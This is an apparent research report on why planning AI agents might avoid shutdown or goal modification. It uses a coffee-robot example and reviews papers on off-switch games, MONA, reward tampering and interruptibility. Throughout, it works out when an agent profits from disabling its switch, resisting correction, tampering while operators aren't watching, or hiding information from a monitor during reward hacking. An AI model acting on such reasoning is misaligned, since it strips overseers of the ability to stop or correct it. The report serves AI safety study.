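If $U$ is 50, disabling the switch has the lowest cost. If $U$ is 20, setting out has the lowest cost, at 11. If being off has no cost, the robot switches itself off for a total cost of 1 and doesn't fetch the coffee. It fetches the coffee and leaves its switch alone only when $U$ is between about 9 and 30.

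The horizon and the critic matter because they change $U$. A designer could set $U$ directly, for example by assigning a cost of 20 to a shutdown and no cost to anything afterwards, whatever the horizon. But the right value depends on the task. With $U$ at 20, a robot facing a 100-step job would switch itself off, because the expected cost of doing so is 21, compared with 92 for setting out.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the treatment of shutdown can reverse an agent's behaviour in this way. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general learner that no computer could run, and a variant that knows its environment from the start. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and his coauthors interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, after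 which it observes and does nothing.

They showed that for an agent that maximizes reward, dying in this sense is worth the same as being stuck forever in a state with reward 0. No designer has to choose that 0, because the sum has no terms after death. If the other rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If the other rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally leave an agent's choices unchanged, but here it turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, because the implicit 0 stays fixed.

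The planners LeCun recommends minimize a cost that never falls below zero, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward that never rises above zero. If the sum of costs stops at shutdown, such a planner is close to the agent that seeks death. It has an incentive to stay on only if its world model keeps predicting states after shutdown and its cost keeps scoring them. Planners that always simulate exactly H steps do this by default, so the missing coffee adds to the cost in every predicted state after shutdown.

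Martin and colleagues also studied an agent that must learn how dangerous its environment is. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, since only its own death could correct it. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it takes falls to zero, whatever the true chance. A planner that learns only from its own uninterrupted recordings could make the same mistake about shutdown and use too low a value of $p$, which raises the limit on a safe horizon. The mistake would not last if the planner also learned from videos of other machines being switched off.

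Martin and his coauthors end the paper by tentatively proposing to use the effect for safety. An agent designed to seek its own termination would be useful only while it was too weak to achieve it, and would shut itself down once it became competent enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would pose a risk, since it needs a safe way to destroy itself. The coffee robot would need a switch within easy reach, or it might look for something more destructive.

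These proofs are about idealized agents, but engineers have seen the same effect in ordinary machine learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied simulated robots that learn by imitation. One network learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner earns a reward for actions that the network classifies as the expert's. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state that it never leaves. Researchers had usually given this state no reward, often without noticing.

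One common reward formula is always positive, which gives agents a reason to delay the end of an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, in which the expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the rewarded step. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing promptly is better than looping only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last one. They calculate that it is about 63%, so looping is better. Another common formula is always negative, which gives agents a reason to end the episode early.

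In the Hopper task, where a simulated one-legged robot has to keep going without falling, this effect alone earned the robot about a third of the expert's score. The researchers used no demonstrations and replaced the trained network with one that gave the same positive reward to every action. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the always-positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The researchers fixed both problems by learning a reward for the absorbing state too, so that the demonstrations determined whether ending the episode was good or bad.

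The robots in these experiments were not planners, and the end of a simulated episode differs from a person shutting a system down. But the Hopper robot learned to stay upright without being given a goal of surviving, because each further step earned reward, which stopped when the episode ended.

### Finished, standing and repeated tasks

LeCun's claim that self-preservation ends with delivery holds for the plain coffee cost at any horizon, but most buyers would want a robot that does more than fetch one cup.

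Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step during which someone is waiting for coffee. It has just delivered a cup, and its world model predicts another order in 15 steps. If the robot is on, the next customer waits 10 steps. If the operators have switched it off by then, the customer waits until the end of the horizon, which is 35 steps if H is 50. With a 0.1 chance of shutdown between orders, leaving the switch alone costs

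$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 35 = 12.5,$$

and disabling it costs 10. The two steps at the switch now add nothing, because nobody is waiting. Any chance of shutdown is enough once H exceeds 25. The quiet time after delivery, when LeCun says people can turn the robot off, is the time when disabling the switch is cheapest.

The answer changes again if people don't order from a robot that is off. Then nobody is waiting after a shutdown, so the cost is 0, whereas a robot that stays on incurs a cost of 10 for every order. The robot's best plan is to switch itself off between orders or make itself hard to find. To avoid both outcomes, a designer would have to decide what cost to assign to a cup that nobody ordered.

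Some tasks have no delivery to make. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* with LeCun, Elliot Olds raised the case of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market, which would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it earning. The reactor controller mentioned earlier is a simpler example. Suppose it incurs a cost of 1 for each step the reactor goes unattended and 0 otherwise. If there is a 0.1 chance that the operators switch it off at the start of the horizon, leaving the switch alone has an expected cost of $0.1 \times H$. Disabling the switch takes the controller away from the reactor for 2 steps, so it costs 2. Disabling the switch is therefore the lower-cost choice only when the horizon is longer than 20 steps, which is the limit the general formula gives with $k$ equal to 0. If the controller can adjust the valves and disable its switch at the same time,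 disabling the switch adds no cost, so no horizon is safe.

Plant engineers already have a partial remedy for shutdown avoidance, which is to provide a backup. If the world model predicts that a person or a second controller will take over at once, the reactor is never unattended, so turning the planner off adds no predicted cost. The planner then has no incentive to avoid shutdown, whatever its planning horizon, though the incentive returns if it expects the backup to do a worse job.

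LeCun would also be right about repeated orders if the cost total restarted with each order and nothing the robot did during one order could lower the cost of the next. Designers can try to arrange this.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent, BoMAI, whose planning stops at a physical boundary. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The agent chooses actions only to maximize reward within the current episode.

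Nothing can leave the room during an episode, so by the time the operator can carry out any plan in the outside world, the agent has already received all the rewards it cares about. Gaining power outside therefore can't help the agent, even if it knows exactly how to do so. The episode is a fixed planning horizon with no critic to estimate value beyond it, and the room prevents the agent's effects on the outside world from changing its rewards before the episode ends.

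Under this design, the agent still has an incentive to avoid shutdown inside the room. Opening the door early gives the lowest possible reward for the remaining steps, so the agent has a reason to keep the operator there. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power within the box. A cost-minimizing version would need a different rule, because a direct translation would assign the remaining steps a cost of 0, and the agent would try to make the operator leave immediately.

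The argument also has a gap, which Cohen and his coauthors discuss at length. The agent learns its world model from experience, so it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes that number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this model predicts the rewards just as well as the correct one. They conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

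To fix this, they make the agent prefer world models that use little memory during an episode. A model that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens should use less memory than one that tracks outside events as they happen. Assuming this, they prove that with a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent will very probably settle on models in which outside events that it caused during an episode don't affect that episode's rewards. To support this assumption, they report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

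The proof covers only the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for the period before that. They call the algorithm wildly intractable because it would have to simulate the entire world under many different models. The agent would have reason to give convincing answers, which aren't always correct, and might try to blackmail the operator, though they argue that such a threat would not be credible. Even a practical version could only talk, because the agent has to stay sealed in a room, so the approach would not work for a delivery robot.

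### MONA: a short horizon with human foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the short horizon and looked for another source of foresight. Their concern was reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action. That reward has two parts:

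$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big(r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\big).$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task. $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer who judges, before seeing any results, how useful the action will be later. In the planning loop's terms, H is 1 and people supply the critic.

Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

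In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made the loan decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary training led the model to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

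The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to shutdown avoidance. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so it works as an automatic off switch. The designers wanted the agent to deliver one block. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can deliver both blocks.

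The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With long horizons it blocked the camera, and with shorter ones it did the task as intended. When they added noise to the approval signal, the agent often failed at the task with short horizons, but at some intermediate horizon it still performed well without blocking the camera. The pattern is the same as in the coffee example, where a horizon can be too short for the job or long enough to make interfering with the switch worthwhile. The grid was small and artificial, and the agent blocked the camera to get a second reward, but the pattern came from an actual optimization and did not depend on the coffee robot's numbers.

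The experiments also support what the critic example suggests. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of what follows under the best policy, the one-step agent behaves exactly like one that optimizes over the whole future. The agent's behavior therefore depends on how people produce the approval. In the loan setting, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent learned to steer the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and the hack came back.

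For the coffee robot, the result depends on what the overseer is asked to judge. An overseer who approves steps that look sensible would approve walking toward the coffee machine and would probably object to a visit to the switch. An overseer who only predicts whether the coffee will arrive should rate the visit highly, because it raises the chance of delivery from 0.9 to 1. Farquhar and his coauthors describe a similar danger with prediction markets, where traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and push up the approval.

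MONA also can't help with harm that takes a single step. If one command disables the switch, only the overseer's disapproval discourages the planner from issuing it. The paper therefore recommends steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable damage, but notes that this may severely constrain very capable systems. Such small steps would be hard to reconcile with hierarchical planning, where one upper-level step may cover hundreds of movements and include a detour that nobody examines.

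A short horizon reduces the incentive to pursue instrumental subgoals but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't pursue them. Longer horizons also don't always earn more. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. An agent with a short horizon can also start a long hack because the first steps happen to be rewarded. Long horizons, in turn, don't always lead to hacking. In a fourth setting, which the team left out of its main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training should have led them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this several times but never settled on it, which the researchers attributed to problems with the training.

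The property that makes MONA safer also means it will nearly always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. When the overseer's estimates are good, it can still do better than copying an expert, because it improves on the expert's choice at each step. But it would struggle to find a move like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Strong Go players first took that move for a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect people to notice and fix those systems' failures. They suggest it when developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitoring to catch them.

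## Whether a planner that models its operators plans against being modified

So far, this report has modeled the operators as a fixed 0.1 chance that the coffee robot stops before it delivers. A better world model could predict what they do and why. More accurate predictions don't always give a planner more reason to resist, because some of them don't affect the score it uses to rank plans.

### Three conditions for avoiding shutdown

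A planner avoids shutdown only if its world model contains the operators, the model predicts that they will intervene, and the planner scores each plan by what happens after the intervention. The table applies these conditions to the coffee robot with a horizon of 50 steps.

| What the planner's predictions include | Set out straight away | Disable the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Operators as people walking about in the corridor | 10 | 12 |
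| Operators who press the switch, but every planned movement still happens | 10 | 12 |
| Operators who press the switch, after which the robot stops moving | 14 | 12 |

In the middle row, the model may predict very accurately that somebody's hand will reach the switch. The planner still assumes that the motors will carry out every movement, so it predicts that the coffee will arrive at step 10 whether or not the hand reaches the switch. A longer horizon doesn't change this. The planner gains by disabling the switch only in the last row.

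Suppose the last row applies and the model also predicts why the operators intervene. If they mostly stop robots that block a crowded corridor, a route around it that is one step longer might cut the risk of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.02. The expected cost of that plan is $0.98 \times 11 + 0.02 \times 50 = 11.78$, slightly less than that of disabling the switch. Taking the longer route because it makes shutdown less likely counts as shutdown avoidance, but few operators would mind.

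The model might also predict that the operators will notice a robot at its switch and stop it for good. If they do so with probability $r$, disabling the switch has an expected cost of $12 + 38r$, which is less than 14 only when $r$ is below about 5%. An attentive operator therefore deters the robot, as Zador argued. However, if the model predicts when operators are watching, the planner could choose to reach the switch when they aren't, such as during a lunch break.

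### Actions as carried out and actions as commanded

A planner's predictions about interventions can depend on what its engineers record. Suppose an operator stops the robot halfway down the corridor, so that the planner has commanded "forward" but the motors have done nothing.

If the log records what the motors did, the world model learns that "forward" always moves the robot and that doing nothing leaves it in place, so the planner predicts a cost of 10 for setting out. If the log records the command instead, the model learns that "forward" sometimes leaves the robot stopped in the corridor permanently, and the predicted cost rises to 14.

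An action in V-JEPA 2-AC is a change in the robot's hand. If engineers calculate that change from where the hand went, they will record a stopped arm as if its action had been to stay still. The problem is harder to avoid if the shutdown is visible, for example because a light on the robot goes out. The model could then learn that the light sometimes goes out whatever the robot does, and that nothing moves afterwards.

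*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) made the distinction precise for reinforcement learning. It adds to a Markov decision process a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without interventions, this is the probability that the policy itself gives to $a$. An intervention might replace the chosen action with "stop".

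Whether an agent learns to work around this rule depends on the algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of each action with the equation

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, and $P_A$ doesn't appear. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn more, does take interventions into account, because they lower the total reward.

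Whether the Sarsa algorithm learns to account for interventions depends on how engineers implement it. Sarsa values an action by looking at the next action instead of the best available next action, and engineers can use either the next action the policy chose or the one that actually happened. If they use the chosen action, Sarsa learns to ignore interventions. If they use the action that happened, it accounts for later interventions but not for one in the present step.

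Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on a small grid where a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and the Sarsa version that uses chosen actions left the switch alone, though individual runs of the latter fluctuated late in training. The other Sarsa version and the evolution strategy disabled it. On a second grid, the agent can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The algorithms that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky, while those that had left it alone drank, because they also failed to account for losing control of their later actions.

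An algorithm could behave well on both grids if its designers decided which interventions to treat as facts about the world. They could log the commands in the whisky case, so that the agent learns what drunkenness does to them, and log the resulting actions in the switch case. Engineers building a planner can also choose which interventions it treats as facts about the world.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong started this line of research with *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one, and showed that Q-learning and a modified Sarsa still learn as if nobody had interrupted them, while ordinary Sarsa does not. This result requires some limits on how often the interruptions occur. For a planner, the corresponding safeguard is to train the world model on the actions actually carried out, so that past interventions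 don't teach it to expect future ones.

A critic can undo that safeguard. Suppose the coffee robot simulates two steps with a model trained on actions as carried out, then adds a critic's estimate of the remaining cost, learned from the costs that followed in the records. Two steps along the corridor with a working switch, the average cost over the remaining 48 steps is $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 48 = 12$. Back at the start with the switch disabled, it is 10. Adding the cost of the two simulated steps gives totals of 14 and 12, so the planner disables the switch. The critic would need records of robots without a working switch, or would have to generalize to them, but the planner would never have to predict a shutdown.

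Langlois and Everitt also looked at an overseer who judges the whole policy. In their test, an agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it could do the task properly or get more reward by exploiting a flaw in the rewards. Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor simulated its policy and, if the simulated agent exploited the flaw, aborted the real task at a heavy penalty. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both and got caught. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, even though it got less reward, because its failure makes the bad reward obvious. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that a planner will behave better once it understands its overseers.

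### When operators change the goal

A modified robot's commands still take effect, unlike those of a robot that has been shut down. Suppose the operators will change the coffee robot's goal to making tea at step 5. A planner that predicts its own later behaviour expects to head for the kettle from then on. Over 50 steps, leaving the operators alone therefore costs 50 by its present cost function. A two-step detour that prevents the change lets it deliver the coffee at a cost of 12, compared with 10 if no change were coming. The detour is worth taking even if the change has only a 6% chance of happening, because the expected cost of leaving the operators alone is then $0.94 \times 10 + 0.06 \times 50 = 12.4$.

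Another planner might score its current ten-movement plan as if it will finish all ten. It compares 10 with 12 and sets out. When the goal changes at step 5, it replans with the new cost and makes tea.

These two planners correspond to designs in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). Both designs judge the predicted future by the agent's current reward function. An agent that considers goal changes works backwards from the last step, predicting which action its later self would choose under whatever reward function it will have by then, and picks its present action accordingly. The paper shows that, under three assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. An agent that ignores goal changes chooses its present action as though it will control all the later ones too,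 and it has no reason to influence its reward function.

Everitt and his coauthors illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds toward a goal area. People want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent walks past the user, who corrects it. The agent that considers goal changes avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores goal changes walks past the user when its route leads there and ends up collecting diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, alters its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds and collects everything.

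Model predictive control plans in the same way as the ignoring agent described by Everitt and colleagues, though they don't discuss model predictive control. Their algorithm simulates the future under each candidate plan, scores all of it with the present reward function and takes the first action of the best plan. The planning loop of model predictive control has no step that predicts that the cost could change. Even training on commands wouldn't add one, because a command to turn left still turns the robot left after the operators change its goal, and only the planner's choice of commands changes.

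This gives LeCun's reliance on later corrections more support than the arguments in the 2019 debate did. A single-level planner with a fixed cost and no critic may disable its off switch but let people replace its cost function. An operator who wants to stop such a robot might therefore do better to give it a new goal, such as standing still, than to use the switch.

Hierarchical planners are less reassuring. An upper-level action such as "go to the coffee machine" covers many movements, and its result depends on what the lower level does in the meantime. Suppose that in 10% of the training records the operators changed the goal partway, and the robot ended up at the kettle. The upper level's model can learn that the action fails 10% of the time, and the planner again compares 14 with 12. A critic trained on the same records would learn this too. In both cases the planner could come to resist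 modification without explicitly predicting its future cost function.

The result for the ignoring agent also depends on two assumptions. First, the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other machines could inspect the agent's stored goal and cooperated only with agents that had certain goals, the agent could gain by changing its goal. Second, the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. A designer who added a penalty for having the wrong goal would violate this assumption.

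### The cost of ignoring changes to oneself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already examined agents that can rewrite themselves. They compare three ways to score the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the goal it will have at that step. It does best by giving itself a goal that every situation satisfies. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and sets its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board.
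- An *ignorant* agent uses its present goal and assumes that it will go on following its present policy. It is indifferent to modifying itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present goal and predicts how modifications will change what it does. It makes only those modifications that leave it equally good at its present goal.

The planning loop is closest to the ignorant agent, which can damage itself because it doesn't count the damage. Suppose a shortcut through the control room saves the coffee robot one step, but the robot would bump a terminal there and change its own goal to tea. The planner calculates a cost of 9 for the shortcut and 10 for the longer route, so it takes the shortcut. Under its present cost function, the shortcut actually costs 50, because the coffee never arrives. A realistic agent would account for this and take the longer route.

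A realistic agent seems the better engineering choice if its goal is right, but Everitt and his coauthors note that if the goal is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Their proofs cover only changes that the agent makes to itself, so the claim about designers is an inference from the same reasoning. The 2019 paper later worked out that reasoning and concluded that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let people change it. For a robot with an untested cost function, letting people change the goal seems to matter more.

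### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable agent to protect its goal because doing so is rational. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They point out that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up the goal of fetching coffee no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal of its own. Choosing one's goals well is a different kind of rationality, which the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't rely on.

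One reply is that the agent decides whether to permit the change while it still has the old goal. At step 0 the coffee robot can compare a future of fetching coffee with one of making tea, and its present cost function ranks coffee as better. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent which judges the future by its present utility function will not choose to modify that function. Hibbard assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed this assumption in 2016 and showed that a realistic agent keeps acting optimally for its original goal even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

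Southan and his coauthors could answer that goals often lapse without a decision, as when people lose interest in a hobby, and that nobody has then chosen badly. This may describe people well. But a planner's cost function is stored in memory and stays the same until something changes it. If the planner can predict and prevent the change, it has to decide whether to do so.

The planner that predicts its later behaviour protects its goal because doing so has a cost of 12 rather than 50, while the ordinary planning loop does not. This is true whichever view of rationality is correct.

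### When a request to stop is evidence

All these planners treat an intervention as an obstacle. But people usually have reasons for stopping a machine, and those reasons might matter to the machine's own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this idea.

The game has a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has a plan worth $U$ to the human, and it moves first. It can carry out the plan without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

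Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out without asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 0.4.$$

If the robot waits, and the human knows what the plan is worth to her and chooses accordingly, she permits the good plan and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 0 = 2.4.$$

The robot gains 2 by leaving the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. By waiting, the robot learns from her decision whether the plan is good. It has no reason to prevent her from stopping it, because she would do so only if the plan were bad.

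The gain from waiting disappears if the robot is certain about its objective. Suppose the designers replace the two possible values with their average and tell the robot that the plan is worth exactly 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.4, but waiting is worth that much only if the human is certain to permit the plan. If she stops it with probability 0.1, waiting is worth 0.36. The robot does better by disabling the switch, because it learns nothing about the plan's value from her decision.

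Replacing an uncertain reward with its average does no harm in an ordinary Markov decision process, because the agent can never learn more about its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch breaks this condition, because a person who uses it reveals something about what she wants. They also show that the gain disappears if the model treats the human as a random event whose probability doesn't depend on the plan's value. The coffee robot's 0.1 chance of shutdown is such an event, as a power cut would be.

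Likewise, no request can change how a planner with a fixed, known cost scores an outcome. But the planner can still be wrong about the world, and a request might correct that. Thorstad relies on this possibility when he criticizes the shutdown literature. He considers a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can press a shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it or leave it alone. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably stop others from pressing the button. Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the request. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when asked, because the dog's preferences after a request differ from its preferences without one.

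In Thorstad's extended version, a human can ask the agent to shut down before it acts. The request is credible evidence that carrying on could lead to a catastrophe, so many agents that would otherwise avoid shutdown should now seek it. Agents that care about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply, since they would rather obey a request than ignore it.

We can check how far this applies to a planner with a fixed cost. Add a guardrail to the coffee robot that costs 1,000 if it scalds someone. The operators ask the robot to stop, and it has just enough time to disable its switch. Complying costs 50 because the coffee never arrives. Disabling the switch and carrying on costs

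$$12 + 1000\,q,$$

where $q$ is the probability of a scalding, given that the operators made the request. Complying is cheaper if $q$ is above 0.038. If operators usually make such requests because of a hazard, $q$ might be 0.3, and the robot compares 50 with 312 and stops. If they usually make them for maintenance, $q$ might be 0.01, and the robot compares 50 with 22 and disables the switch.

Thorstad's argument therefore works for a planner when its cost covers the harm and its world model has learned what requests tend to mean. It fails when the cost omits the harm, which is the case his critics worry about most. His other reason, respect for people's wishes, would require an additional term in the cost.

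### Learning the goal instead of fixing it

Designers could keep the gain from the off-switch game by building planners that learn their objective from people. Everitt and colleagues analysed two versions in 2019. The first treats what people say and do as evidence of what they want, and plans to satisfy those wants. The second pursues the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating their answers. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, the first type of planner goes to the user as early as possible, provided it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy.

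Such agents can plan for several possible goals at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. Their remaining incentive is to learn more about the goal, which is usually welcome, but the paper warns that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user for information. Learning also reintroduces a way to ignore corrections, because an agent that weighs evidence may decide that a correction is uninformative, whereas the ordinary planning loop adopts whatever cost the operators install.

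LeCun deliberately excludes the intrinsic cost from learning, so his design can't use either version without changing a central feature. A planner could store a range of possible costs and minimize their average, but if it fixes that average before it acts, it again chooses the plan worth exactly 0.4.

### Where deference breaks down

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors don't claim that the robot should always defer. Their own counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the plan is worth. In the example above, waiting is then worth

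$$(1-\varepsilon) \times 2.4 + \varepsilon \times 0.4 \times (-5) = 2.4 - 4.4\,\varepsilon,$$

which is better than 0.4 as long as the human is wrong less than about 45% of the time. A robot this uncertain should defer even to a rather unreliable person.

If the robot has gathered evidence and now thinks the plan is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 3.91 and waiting is worth $3.96 - 4.01\,\varepsilon$. The robot defers only if the human is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time. The more a machine learns about what people want, the less willing it is to let them stop it, unless they make very few mistakes. The paper's own model of human error makes mistakes likely only when little is at stake, but it has the same tendency. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a game in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot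 estimates her utilities from it. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only when it is uncertain.

A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in value grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They recommend that designers represent the real uncertainty accurately, which is much harder than adding uncertainty.

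Ryan Carey questioned the accuracy condition in a 2018 paper on this approach. The robot may ignore shutdown commands if the designers make a mistake in the range of goals it considers possible, which is when people most need the switch to work. Suppose the robot considers only goals on which the plan is worth between 3 and 5, although it is really worth −5. When the human reaches for the switch, none of these goals makes her choice sensible, so the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. It will then disable the switch, and further objections will not change its conclusion.

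Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors concede that a robot could also disable its switch, find out what the human wants by some other means, and then decide. If this were reliable and carried no penalty, it would be worth 2.4, the same as waiting for a perfect human and more than waiting for one who makes mistakes. Sven Neth, whom Thorstad cites as a critic of the approach, adds that an AI system may not value learning, and may not be certain that it will learn what people prefer.

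The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the plan. Researchers later studied a partially observable version, in which each side can know things the other doesn't. They found that the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose only the coffee robot can tell whether its cup is secure, and only the operator can see whether there are visitors in the corridor. Each of the four combinations is equally likely. With a secure cup, the delivery is worth 1 either way. With a loose cup, it is worth 6 if the corridor is empty and −6 if there are visitors. If the robot always waits for permission, the operator can't tell whether the cup is secure, so she stops the robot whenever there are visitors, because a delivery is then worth −2.5 on average. The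 average value of this policy is $(1 + 0 + 6 + 0)/4 = 1.75$. If the robot goes ahead when the cup is secure and waits only when it is loose, the average value rises to $(1 + 1 + 6 + 0)/4 = 2$.

By the operator's own standards, both she and the robot do better if the robot bypasses her half the time. If the robot could report whether the cup was secure, waiting would also be worth 2, and the robot would gain nothing by bypassing her. But this works only if she can understand and trust the report, which gets harder as the robot's world model contains more and more that she can't check.

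## Whether a cost for resisting correction would work

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to accept shutdown by leaving it uncertain about its goal. LeCun's design keeps the cost function fixed, so its designers would have to add a penalty for resisting correction. LeCun expects safeguards of this kind to be enough. We can calculate how large the penalty would have to be for the coffee robot.

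### The size of the penalty

With a horizon of 50 steps, setting out straight away costs 14 and disabling the switch first costs 12. Suppose a camera watches the switch, and the robot incurs a penalty of $P$ if the camera catches it tampering. If the planner predicts that this will happen with probability $q$, disabling the switch costs $12 + qP$. The robot leaves the switch alone only if

$$qP > 2.$$

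A penalty of 5 works if the camera always catches the robot, but fails once the chance of being caught drops below 0.4. In general, the expected penalty $qP$ has to exceed $p(H-k) - d$, the amount the robot saves by tampering, so a longer horizon requires a larger penalty.

| Horizon H | Saving from disabling the switch | Penalty must exceed, if caught every time | If caught 40% of the time | If caught 1% of the time |
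|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 200 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 | 17.5 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 97 | 242.5 | 9,700 |

A critic has the same effect as a longer horizon, so a developer who improves the critic without changing the penalty may bring the tampering back.

Engineers meet the same threshold when they turn a constraint, such as a temperature limit, into a cost for violating it. If that cost rises in proportion to the violation, and rises faster than the violation reduces the planner's other costs, the plan with the lowest total cost respects the limit exactly. A cost that does this is called an exact penalty. A cost that rises with the square of the violation usually leaves a small violation in the plan, because a tiny violation adds almost no cost.

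For the coffee robot, any penalty above 97 works as well as a hard constraint if the robot is certain to incur it for resisting. LeCun's claim therefore holds for behaviour that designers can define and always detect. With a hard constraint, designers also don't have to recalculate the penalty whenever the horizon changes. But if detection is uncertain, the constraint has to allow some risk. A planner that discards plans with more than a 1% chance of setting off the camera will accept one with a 0.9% chance, without any penalty.

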